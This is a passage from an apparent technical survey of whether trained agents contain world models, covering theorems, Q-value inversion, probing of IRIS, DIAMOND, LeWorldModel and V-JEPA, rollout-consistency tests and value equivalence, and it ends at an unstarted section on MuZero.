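The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and a second theorem shows that a better proof wouldn't change this. The theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Any list of best actions is compatible with a world in which all actions do equally well, whether they succeed 1% or 99% of the time. So even an optimal agent of this kind may have a policy that gives no bound on any transition probability.

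The theorem shows only that success at immediate goals is no evidence for or against a world model. A short-sighted agent could still have one, because an engineer could build it in and the agent could use it for immediate goals only.

### The experiment

Richens and his colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence, but the recovery still worked because the agents did well on average.

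These agents were model-based, however. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the procedure then recovered those estimates from the agent's choices. This fairly tests the recovery procedure, but it can't show that an agent trained without an explicit world model learns an implicit one.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and that it sees its whole environment, which excludes many real systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

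For agents that randomise, the outsider looks for the value of $k$ at which the more probable first action changes. The failure rate must be below one half for this to work, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices contain no information about the ramp. The guarantee is also weaker. For the ramp with $\delta = 0.2$ and 500 attempts, the bound is about 0.028, compared with 0.02 for a deterministic agent. With five attempts it is 0.58, which is nearly useless.

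The result for hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the foot of the ramp and drive forward as often as the goal requires, without noticing. Only its first decision requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true states, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

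The third extension requires less generality of the agent. The goal "at most 250 successes in 500 attempts" is huge when written out, because it lists every permitted order of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as seven successes in a row or a single failure. At $p = 0.8$, the probability of a single failure is 0.2, which is lower than the 0.21 for seven successes in a row but higher than the 0.17 for eight. If an optimal agent chooses the run of successes at seven but the single failure at eight, $p$ must lie between about 0.797 and 0.812. The error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound.

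These proofs make it clearer why the original theorem holds. Its goals are close to being questions about probabilities, which the agent answers with its first move, so it isn't surprising that an agent that answers them all correctly has the probabilities somewhere in its policy. The theorem assumes that agents that are general in the ordinary sense, say at household chores or programming, are also good at goals like these, but whether they are is an open question.

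### From values to world models

A different route starts from numbers that many agents compute anyway. A Q-value $Q(s,a,g)$ is the total reward that an agent expects for goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Q-values obey the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\bigr],$$

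where $r$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$, $V$ is the value of being there and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Reinforcement learning normally takes the transition probabilities $P$ as given by the environment and solves for $Q$. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranged the equation to infer the dynamics from a fully trained value function. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, object that this method covers only deterministic worlds with a single goal and needs a condition on the value function that rarely holds in practice. Their own work, to which Richens also contributed, asks how many goals it takes to fix $P$.

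Suppose an action leads to room A, B or C with unknown probabilities. For one goal, the bracket in the equation equals 1 in A and 0.5 in both B and C, and the action's Q-value is 0.75. The probability of A must then be 0.5, but the probabilities of B and C remain unknown because both rooms have the same value. For a second goal, the bracket equals 1 in B and 0.2 in the other two rooms, and the Q-value is 0.44. B must therefore have probability 0.3 and C 0.2. Letcher and colleagues prove that, when transitions are random and any state might come next, the Q-values for as many goals as there are states determine the transition probabilities for almost any choice of rewards. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, a single goal is enough for almost any reward function, but many common reward functions are exceptions. For example, in a maze with a reward only at the exit, two squares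 at the same distance from it have the same value, so the Q-values don't determine which of them an action leads to.

Letcher and colleagues extract the model by adjusting a candidate $P$ until it best fits the agent's fixed Q-values. They tested this on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, with an agent that had learned to bring the arm's fingertip to four positions. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies performed close to optimally on goals the agent had never seen, including reaching a set joint velocity, although the agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

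This is stronger evidence than the experiment with model-based agents, because nobody gave the Reacher agent a world model. The results don't cover agents without Q-values or agents that see only part of the state. In MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the models extracted from an agent trained on positions and another trained on velocities were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this to mean that agents with different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But the two models share most of their mistakes, which may come from the training or extraction method instead of from anything the agents learned about the car.

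### Containing a model and using one

The Reacher agent also illustrates the difference between having information and using it. An agent of this type computes a Q-value for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. Its design includes no step that predicts the arm's next position. Researchers, not the agent, extracted the model and used it to train the new policies that reached the velocity goals. *General agents contain world models* proves that the policy encodes a world model, and states explicitly that this does not prove the agent uses the model to plan.

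The theorems also don't imply that a probe would find the model. In the ramp example, the number 0.8 can be recovered only by comparing the answers for all six values of $k$ and finding where they switch. To give any one of those answers, a network only has to output "left" or "right", and its activations may contain nothing from which a linear probe could read the probability. The information must be spread over the network's responses to many goals, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the encoding can be.

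The recovered model isn't divided into objects either. The doorway puzzle has 342 arrangements of player and box, so with four moves, a complete model of its dynamics is a list of 1,368 outcomes. The theorem wouldn't apply to this puzzle, but a recovered model would have the same format. Someone who knew what a box was could use the list to work out which pushes are possible and to see that every solution passes through the doorway. But the list contains only numbered states, and pushes of the same box from different squares are separate entries.

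The objection is clearest for a lookup table that gives the right action for every goal and every history. Such a table would meet the theorem's definition of a competent agent, and the procedure would extract an accurate world model from it, although the table never predicts anything. A table also gives no action for a situation missing from its entries. Li and colleagues refuse to call a tic-tac-toe table of this kind a model of the game, partly because debates about world models are about how a system works and whether its success will carry over to new situations.

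One reply is that no real agent could be such a table, because even two states, two actions and a depth of three give more than $2^{4096}$ goals, a number with over 1,200 digits. A network of realistic size would have to compress the table, and computing the answers from a world model is an obvious way to do it. This is plausible, but the argument depends on size, which is not part of the theorem. It is also much weaker for the goals that the proofs use. Cifuentes needs only a small set of them, whose written length grows in proportion to $n$, and a table for those would easily fit in a network.

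The theorem has one advantage over probing, which is that a trained probe may have computed the world model itself. The theorem's procedure involves no training and is the same for every agent, so everything it recovers must come from the policy. *General agents contain world models* also suggests that intervention experiments risk circular reasoning, because expecting sensible behaviour after an edit already assumes a causal world model. That criticism seems misplaced for work like the Othello-GPT edits, in which researchers measured whether the predicted moves fitted the edited board and could have found that they didn't.

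The theorem is consistent with a narrower form of Brooks's position. He argued against explicit internal representations, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs any. It shows that an agent can't succeed at long chains of goals if its policy lacks information about how the world responds. The proof also depends on goals that force the agent to commit before it has seen how any attempt turns out. A robot that may try the ramp a few times before choosing between left and right can get the probability from the world itself, much as Brooks recommended.

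## Probing studies of objects and physical state

The theorems leave open what form an agent's information about the world takes, so probes are needed to find out whether a network represents something like the position of a ball. Explicit world models are a natural place to look, because such a position is clearly useful for predicting what happens next.

### How the probed models work

IRIS predicts video games much as a language model predicts text. One network compresses each 64×64 frame into a 4×4 grid of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. A transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens from the tokens of recent frames and the player's actions.

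DIAMOND is a diffusion model that works directly on images. During training, the network learns to remove noise added to real frames, given the preceding frames and actions. To predict a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in several steps. The network shrinks the image in stages to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then expands it back to full size. Skip connections carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half.

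DreamerV3 keeps a running memory. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out, three of its components are

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t),\qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory, which depends on the previous step and the last action $a_{t-1}$. The second part, $z_t$, summarises the current image $x_t$ given that memory, and $\hat z_t$ predicts $z_t$ without the image. Feeding $\hat z_t$ back in place of $z_t$ produces a rollout (a sequence of predicted states). DreamerV3 learns its policy entirely inside such rollouts, so it is a case of background planning. When it acts, the policy maps $h_t$ and $z_t$ directly to an action. The method performs well on tasks from Atari games to Minecraft, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

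A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the latent state of the next frame and never has to draw the frame. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder that turns an image into a latent $z$ of 192 numbers, and a predictor that takes a latent and an action and outputs the next latent. With prediction error as the only objective, the encoder could succeed by giving every image the same latent, a failure called collapse. LeWorldModel therefore minimises

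$$|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where the second term penalises a set of latents $Z$ that isn't spread out like a Gaussian cloud of equal width in every direction.

LeWorldModel chooses actions by search. Given a picture of the goal, the planner samples 300 random action sequences, rolls each one out in the predictor and measures the squared distance $|\hat z_H - z_g|^2$ between the final predicted latent and the goal's latent. It keeps the best 30 sequences, samples new ones around them and repeats this up to 30 times.

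### Ball, paddle and score

Zhang fitted probes to IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, with labels from the Atari's memory. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The best layer's linear probes reached these $R^2$ values:

| Property | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
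| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the ball result is informative, because a probe can already read the paddle and the game score from the pixels, and even the ball result is weaker evidence than the table suggests. On an empty stretch of screen, the ball's column is close to a sum of the pixels, each weighted by its column number. A probe that finds nothing useful should score about 0 if its weights are properly penalised, so the pixel probe's score of −1.31 means that it overfitted to accidental patterns. Overfitting is easy with 12,288 numbers in each 64×64 colour frame and only 10,000 frames. With more data or a stronger penalty, the pixel probe might have found the ball too.

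The comparison with a randomly initialised model isn't very informative, because that model scored −1.14 even on the paddle's position. The position is present in the input, so the model lost information that an untrained network would normally pass on.

In IRIS, a probe can read the ball's horizontal position with a score of 0.83 from the network that compresses frames into tokens. The transformer that predicts the future raises this score by only 0.02, so most of the spatial information that probes can read comes from compressing images rather than from learning how the game unfolds. Zhang interprets this as a division of labour, with the first network handling space and the second handling time, but notes that probes on single frames can't fully test this interpretation.

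In DIAMOND, the ball's position is easiest to decode at the bottleneck. In one of the later layers, a linear probe scores −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scores 0.91, so Zhang's summary that the representations are approximately linear doesn't hold throughout the network. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes locate the ball with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

The ball's vertical position in Breakout matters because it determines how soon the ball reaches the paddle. An $R^2$ of 0.58 leaves a typical error of about 65% of the position's standard deviation, and nonlinear probes raised the $R^2$ only to 0.59 for IRIS and 0.63 for DIAMOND. It is unclear whether the models use this position information, because Zhang did not compare the edits with edits along a random direction. Shifting IRIS's activations along the paddle direction changed its predictions about 16 times as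 much as shifting them along a ball direction. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but the paddle also takes up more of the picture, which could explain the larger change.

### Blocks and robot arms

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on two manipulation tasks. In Push-T, the agent is a dot that pushes a T-shaped block around a flat surface. In OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm picks up a cube. The scores below are correlations between the probe's output and the true value, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

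| Property | Task | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | Push-T | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Block position | Push-T | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | Push-T | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| Cube position | Cube | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Position of the arm's tip | Cube | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Yaw of the arm's tip | Cube | 0.124 | 0.213 |
| Cube yaw | Cube | 0.062 | 0.164 |
| Joint velocity | Cube | 0.095 | 0.386 |

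Probes can easily read these positions from LeWorldModel's 192-number latent, even though the model was not trained to reconstruct images. Maes and colleagues compared it with two other trained models but not with raw pixels or an untrained encoder. The probes therefore show that the latent retains positions, but not that the network had to compute them.

The velocity scores are low because LeWorldModel encodes one frame at a time, and a still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A probe on a single frame can only infer velocity from regularities in the data, such as an arm in a certain posture usually moving down. DINO-WM, one of the two comparison models, presumably reached a correlation of 0.85 for joint velocity this way, since it also encodes frames separately and the training data came from a scripted routine.

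Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how much the number of frames matters. They probed DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on three simple control tasks, and held out whole episodes for testing. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Most position errors fell between 0 and 7%, and velocity errors between 3 and 22%.

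On CartPole, where a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 had velocity errors of 10 to 11% with three frames of context. With one frame, the error rose to about 130%, worse than the probe with shuffled labels. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities along with the images, the error fell to between 1 and 2%. The error for DreamerV3, which has memory, fell only from 9.5 to 8.1%. *Reverse-engineering memory in DreamerV3*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda, examines how the model stores information over time.

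The angle results need another explanation, since a gripper's orientation is visible in an image. Linear probes have more difficulty with angles because 359° and 1° are nearly the same orientation but very different numbers. However, nonlinear probes also failed. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, which may explain part of the result for the cube but not for the arm.

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, confirmed that the yaw of the arm's tip is nearly unreadable in LeWorldModel, with correlations of at most 0.11. They then trained a network of the same design with an added objective to make the arm's state readable from each latent and the change in its joint angles readable from pairs of latents. The correlation for yaw rose to 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a nonlinear one, and the network also planned better. The images therefore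 contain the yaw, and a latent of 192 numbers has room for it, but training to predict the next latent was not enough to make the encoder keep it.

The figures depend on the set-up. Yan and colleagues report correlations of about 0.5 for the same yaw using features from DINOv2, the pretrained image network inside DINO-WM. For the same features, Maes and colleagues report 0.83 with a linear probe and 0.92 with a nonlinear one.

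### When good read-outs go with worse planning

The simplest task that Maes and colleagues used gave the most awkward result. In TwoRoom, a dot has to move from one room to a target in another through the only door in the dividing wall. LeWorldModel's latent gives the dot's position as accurately as that of PLDM, another JEPA, and much more accurately than DINO-WM's if the probe is linear. Yet both rivals plan better:

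| Model | Linear probe for position | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.996 | 84% |
| PLDM | 0.996 | 97% |
| DINO-WM | 0.824 | 100% |

Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) obtained the success rate for LeWorldModel in *Sub-JEPA* by retesting it with six random seeds, and took the other two rates from Maes and colleagues. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) reran the released LeWorldModel and their own DINO-WM, which succeeded 85.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. Random actions succeeded 25% of the time.

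Maes and colleagues conclude that the representation contains enough information and that the problem must be elsewhere, for instance in the predictor or the planning procedure. Probing can fail to detect a bad predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this on CartPole by giving a planner the true simulator and adding noise to the simulator's transitions. The planner's reward fell, but the state remained perfectly decodable.

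A probe can pick out the directions that encode position and ignore the rest, but the planner's distance counts every direction equally. For example, a latent might contain two numbers, the agent's position and a value that varies for reasons unrelated to the task. The goal's latent is $(5, 0)$. One plan ends at the goal position with the latent $(5, 3)$, and another ends two units short at $(3, 0)$. Their squared distances from the goal's latent are 9 and 4, so the planner picks the second plan, which misses the goal, even though a probe could read the position perfectly from the first number.

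LeWorldModel's training may encourage something like this. The Gaussian term pushes the latent to spread equally in all 192 directions, but the dot's position has only two coordinates, so the encoder must fill many directions with something else. Maes and colleagues themselves suggest that the term works poorly in such a simple environment. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to small random projections of the latent rather than the whole latent, success in TwoRoom rose to 95%. Oberweger and colleagues also tested Delta-JEPA, which has no Gaussian term and prevents collapse by training the model so that the agent's actions can be recovered from the change in the latent. It succeeded 99.8% of the time.

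Both results make the Gaussian term the likely cause. They don't show whether the harm comes from distorted distances or a worse predictor, because LeWorldModel's rollouts in TwoRoom also drift further from the truth than those of Zhao and colleagues' version.

### Physics inside video models

V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 learn from ordinary videos by predicting the latents of parts hidden during training. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) found that V-JEPA reliably distinguishes videos that obey the laws of physics from those that violate them. Even a version trained on one week of unique video did significantly better than chance.

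Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that physical information emerges about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2's encoder. Middle layers work better than the final ones for detecting impossible events. Probes for detecting shuffled frames show the same pattern, which fits the idea that the middle layers encode the order of events. The pattern isn't a general effect of depth, because it doesn't appear in probes for counting objects or classifying images. Joseph and colleagues suspect that velocity information is most closely tied to the right object in the middle layers, while the last layers serve the training objective, but they leave testing this to future work.

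Later measurements don't agree on the depth. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2's score on one set of test videos rose from 52% a quarter of the way through the network to 86% at the final layer. On another set, it rose from 16% at a quarter to 54% at three quarters. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) probed layers 0 to 11 of a video model and got its best accuracy, 70.1%, at layer 5. The paper presents this as consistent with Joseph and colleagues' finding. But layer 0 reached 69.8%, and accuracy at that layer varied by 3.5 points between test splits, so the 0.3-point difference is weak evidence of any rise. The probes may have relied on visual differences between possible and impossible videos that are already available at layer 0.

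### Do readable positions mean separate objects?

A probe for the ball's column doesn't test whether the network represents the ball as a single object that persists as it moves. Zhang's Breakout setup always has one paddle and one ball to label, so a network that represents the whole screen as a single pattern could still have a direction for the ball's position. It would be evidence of separate objects if, for example, editing the ball's position left the paddle where it was, or a probe trained with one ball also worked with two. Neither Zhang nor Maes and colleagues ran such a test.

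The designs don't force the models to represent objects separately either. Each IRIS token represents a 16×16 patch of the frame, whatever it contains, so the ball moves from token to token and sometimes shares one with the bricks. When Zhang replaced the tokens one at a time, the most important one covered a region with bricks and the score, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. LeWorldModel encodes the entire scene in one vector.

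In a test that bears on persistence, Maes and colleagues also measured LeWorldModel's surprise, meaning the gap between its prediction and what actually followed, when an object suddenly jumped to a random place or changed colour. Jumps raised surprise significantly in all three environments, and colour changes didn't. This suggests that the model expects objects to move continuously, but a network with no notion of an object would produce the same result if it expected successive latents to be similar and its encoder largely ignored colour.

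A case with two objects gives more reason for doubt. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained a small version of LeWorldModel on a scene with a white ball that bounces around by itself and a red ball that moves only when the agent acts on it. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

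Zhu and colleagues tested whether the distance between two frames' latents increases with the distance between a ball's positions in those frames. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball but −0.0008 for the red ball, which the agent has to control. Planning succeeded in 1.1% of trials when the target was four steps away and in none when it was eight. After they added a training objective that made both balls' positions readable from the latents, the red ball's correlation rose to 0.43 and success at four steps rose to 92.4%.

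A probe can find information that distances miss, so the red ball's position might still have been in the latent. In the cube task, Zhu and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.02 in their own copy of LeWorldModel, yet it planned successfully 66% of the time, compared with 46% for random actions, and the probes of Maes and colleagues recovered the cube's position almost perfectly. Still, the two-ball failure shows that a model can learn to predict its own latents without representing each object in a usable form. Some designers therefore give each object a separate slot in the latent state.

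### What an affordance probe would test

Zhang, Maes and colleagues, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took their labels from state variables such as positions, angles and velocities. None of them tested whether a network represents what the agent could do, or compared a network with brain recordings or with people's judgements of what a scene allows.

Yan and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing for affordances by probing for actions. A linear probe recovered the robot's action from two successive latents of their improved network, with a correlation of 0.80. But this action had already happened, so the result doesn't show which other actions were possible. The Othello probes that separate legal from illegal moves are a better template for a test of affordances.

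In Breakout, a suitable label would be "the paddle can still reach the ball". Suppose the ball will come down 20 columns away from the paddle, which moves at most 3 columns per frame. With 10 frames left, the paddle can reach the ball because it can cover 30 columns, but with 5 frames left it can cover only 15. As with getting behind a box in Sokoban, no weighted sum of the positions and velocities gives the answer in general, because whether the paddle can reach the ball depends on the distance in either direction and on the time left.

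The probe labels also omit salient states. In TwoRoom, every route between the rooms passes through the door, but Maes and colleagues probed only for the dot's coordinates, not for states such as whether the dot still has to go through the door to reach its target.

An explicit world model might not need to store affordances in its latent state, because a planner can work them out from the model's predictions. To find out whether a block can move left, the planner can input a push to the left and check whether the model predicts that the block will move. This works only if the model correctly predicts what each action does, including actions that rarely or never occurred in the training data.

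## Tests of whether the learned dynamics are right

A planner compares actions by their predicted consequences, so it can choose badly even when a probe reads the present state perfectly. Prediction errors also compound over a rollout, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If a Sokoban simulator gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it predicts all six moves of the doorway solution correctly 94% of the time, but all the moves of a 100-move solution only 37% of the time. Errors in continuous quantities grow gradually. If a simulator has a cart's speed wrong by 0.1 metres per second, its predicted position is off by 6 centimetres after 0.6 seconds.

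Frequent replanning limits the effect of prediction errors. Maes and colleagues have LeWorldModel carry out only the first few actions of a plan before planning again from a new frame, because errors accumulate as the planning horizon grows. But replanning doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, such as a wrong first push in the doorway puzzle.

### What next-move accuracy can hide

The simplest test of a model's dynamics is whether its next prediction is legal, and much of the early work on Othello-GPT relied on it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can score well on this test with no information about the board. In the paper's variant of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that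 always gives every column a probability of one in seven predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

The test fails because two different states can allow the same next move and differ only much later. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, there is always some sequence of moves that is legal from one state and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this theorem. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Othello-GPT failed this test when it treated one board differently depending on the opening. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the right continuations after each. The one-in-seven program finds no sequence that is legal from one state and illegal from the other,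 because it accepts every move in every state.

Vafa and colleagues' main example is a set of transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Almost every turn the transformers predicted was legal, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The reconstruction method may account for some of these oddities, but it can't explain why route planning broke down when detours forced the taxi off its predicted path.

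In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and three colleagues propose probing for world models by examining a trained network's inductive bias, or how it generalises from limited data. Two networks can predict equally well on familiar data and still generalise differently if only one bases its predictions on the true state.

### Faithful models and latent rollout consistency

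Legal and illegal continuations are a natural test for games and street maps, but a swinging pole has no illegal next position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a test for explicit world models of such continuous systems. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that really follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the model's encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$, and let $\hat f$ be the learned dynamics. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is that, for every state and action,

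$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)).$$

Encoding a state and then predicting the next latent must give the same latent as acting in the environment and then encoding the result. The encoder $r$ must also give different states different latents, so that the model keeps all information about the state. Without this second condition, a collapsed encoder, which maps every state to the same latent, would pass because that latent is perfectly predictable.

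Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency (LRC) to measure how closely a model meets the first condition. They encode the start of a recorded episode, feed the model the recorded actions for $H$ steps without further observations, and compare the predicted latent with the one the encoder produces from the recorded observations. LRC is the $R^2$ between the two, averaged over the latent's coordinates with more weight on those that vary more. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon, and a model that does no better than predicting the average latent scores 0%. Nonlinear probes test the second condition, though a good probe score can't prove that every state has its own latent.

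Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied this to three kinds of model. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing images, and LeWorldModel learns without rewards or image reconstruction. The tasks were CartPole, Reacher and Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a pole by turning it directly instead of moving a cart. They trained each model on each task with four random seeds, once from pixels and once from the simulator's true state, and tested the rollouts on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They chose easy tasks because a model that can't learn accurate dynamics here is unlikely to learn them in a harder world.

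### High reward with poor rollouts

Agents could earn high rewards with rollouts that were inaccurate after only a few steps. These are some of the CartPole results, where "frame and velocities" means a single image together with the true velocities of the cart and pole:

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
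| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Frame and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | Frame and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Given the same input, TD-MPC2 earned more than four times as much reward as LeWorldModel, although its 30-step predictions were almost useless and LeWorldModel's were good. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks contain predictive information of their own, which makes up for the poor rollouts. Their explanation fits the work of Letcher and colleagues, who extracted accurate dynamics from an agent's Q-values. Accurate rollouts matter even less when DreamerV3 acts, because it uses rollouts only in training.

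LeWorldModel has no policy, so it has to predict far enough ahead to plan the swing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute its low reward to the swing taking longer than 30 steps. They had replaced its usual planning objective, the distance between latents, with one computed from decoded physical states. Distorted latent distances may explain its poor planning in TwoRoom, but they can't explain the failure here.

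Rollouts from pixels deteriorated faster than rollouts from true states. On CartPole, the pixel predictions of all three models diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps (0.6 seconds). Velocity was part of the problem. Probes read it less accurately than position, and prediction errors were largest when the cart or pole moved fast. Adding the true velocities to three frames of video raised TD-MPC2's 10-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, but did not help DreamerV3.

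A second experiment showed that a model can also fail when its input is missing no information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's true state through up to three layers of a fixed scrambling function before giving it to the models. The function is reversible, so no information is lost. LeWorldModel solved the task with no layers or one layer but failed with two or three, and its LRC fell along with its reward.

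Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the three models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This fits the pixel versions but is hard to reconcile with the state version of LeWorldModel, which solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps. Differences in training data also weaken the comparison between models. Half of LeWorldModel's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test episodes, whereas TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from their own attempts at the task. Some of these two models' low scores may reflect unfamiliar situations, and their rollouts might be better along the paths they normally take.

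### Three constructed failures

To find out how probe scores, rollout accuracy and reward can come apart, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also built planners with known faults. These planners contained no learned model. Each used the true CartPole simulator to try out 50 random action sequences, carried out the first action of the best one and then planned again. The experimenters added noise in one place at a time:

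| Fault | Probe score | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transitions, plain state | Perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Noisy transitions, scrambled state | Linear poor from the start, nonlinear perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Exact transitions, noisy encoder | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

As the previous section described, probes can't detect noisy transitions when the state is plain. Scrambling the state causes the opposite error, because a linear probe then scores badly even when there is no noise and the planner works well.

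A low LRC doesn't always mean that the learned dynamics are wrong or that the agent will perform poorly. With the noisy encoder, the dynamics are exact, but a small error in the starting state grows into a large one over 30 steps. The planner can still do well because it encodes the state again at every decision.

### Models that only have to predict value

Defenders of planning with unfaithful models can also deny that a model needs to be faithful. A planner needs to know which action is best, and much of the state may not affect that. Kim (2026), *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, therefore distinguishes sufficiency for predicting future observations from sufficiency for choosing good actions. A latent state that predicts observations well can still blur a difference that decides the reward, and a much smaller state that omits most of the picture can still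 support good choices. Kim concludes that probe scores and video predictions are not evidence of planning ability.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, define

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,],$$

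where $\pi$ picks the action $A$, $r$ is now the reward, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The result is the expected reward of one step plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same result for every combination of the two.

In the earlier example of three rooms, an action led to A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected value was 0.75 for a goal that valued A at 1 and the other rooms at 0.5. A model in which the action leads to A and B with probability 0.5 each, and never to C, has the wrong dynamics but also gives 0.75. For the second goal, which valued B at 1 and the other rooms at 0.2, the model gives 0.6, but the correct value is 0.44.

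Fewer wrong models pass the test as it includes more policies and value functions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities have 1,900 degrees of freedom. Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that, with policies that cover every action, 10 independent value functions can leave up to 1,000 of these undetermined, while 20 leave none. So a model that is value equivalent for every goal must be the true one, and the reply to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider works only for agents with a limited range of goals.

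Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. The value-trained models led to better policies in small navigation, ball-catching and pole-balancing tasks, especially when the models had too little capacity to represent everything.

### What MuZero's model learns

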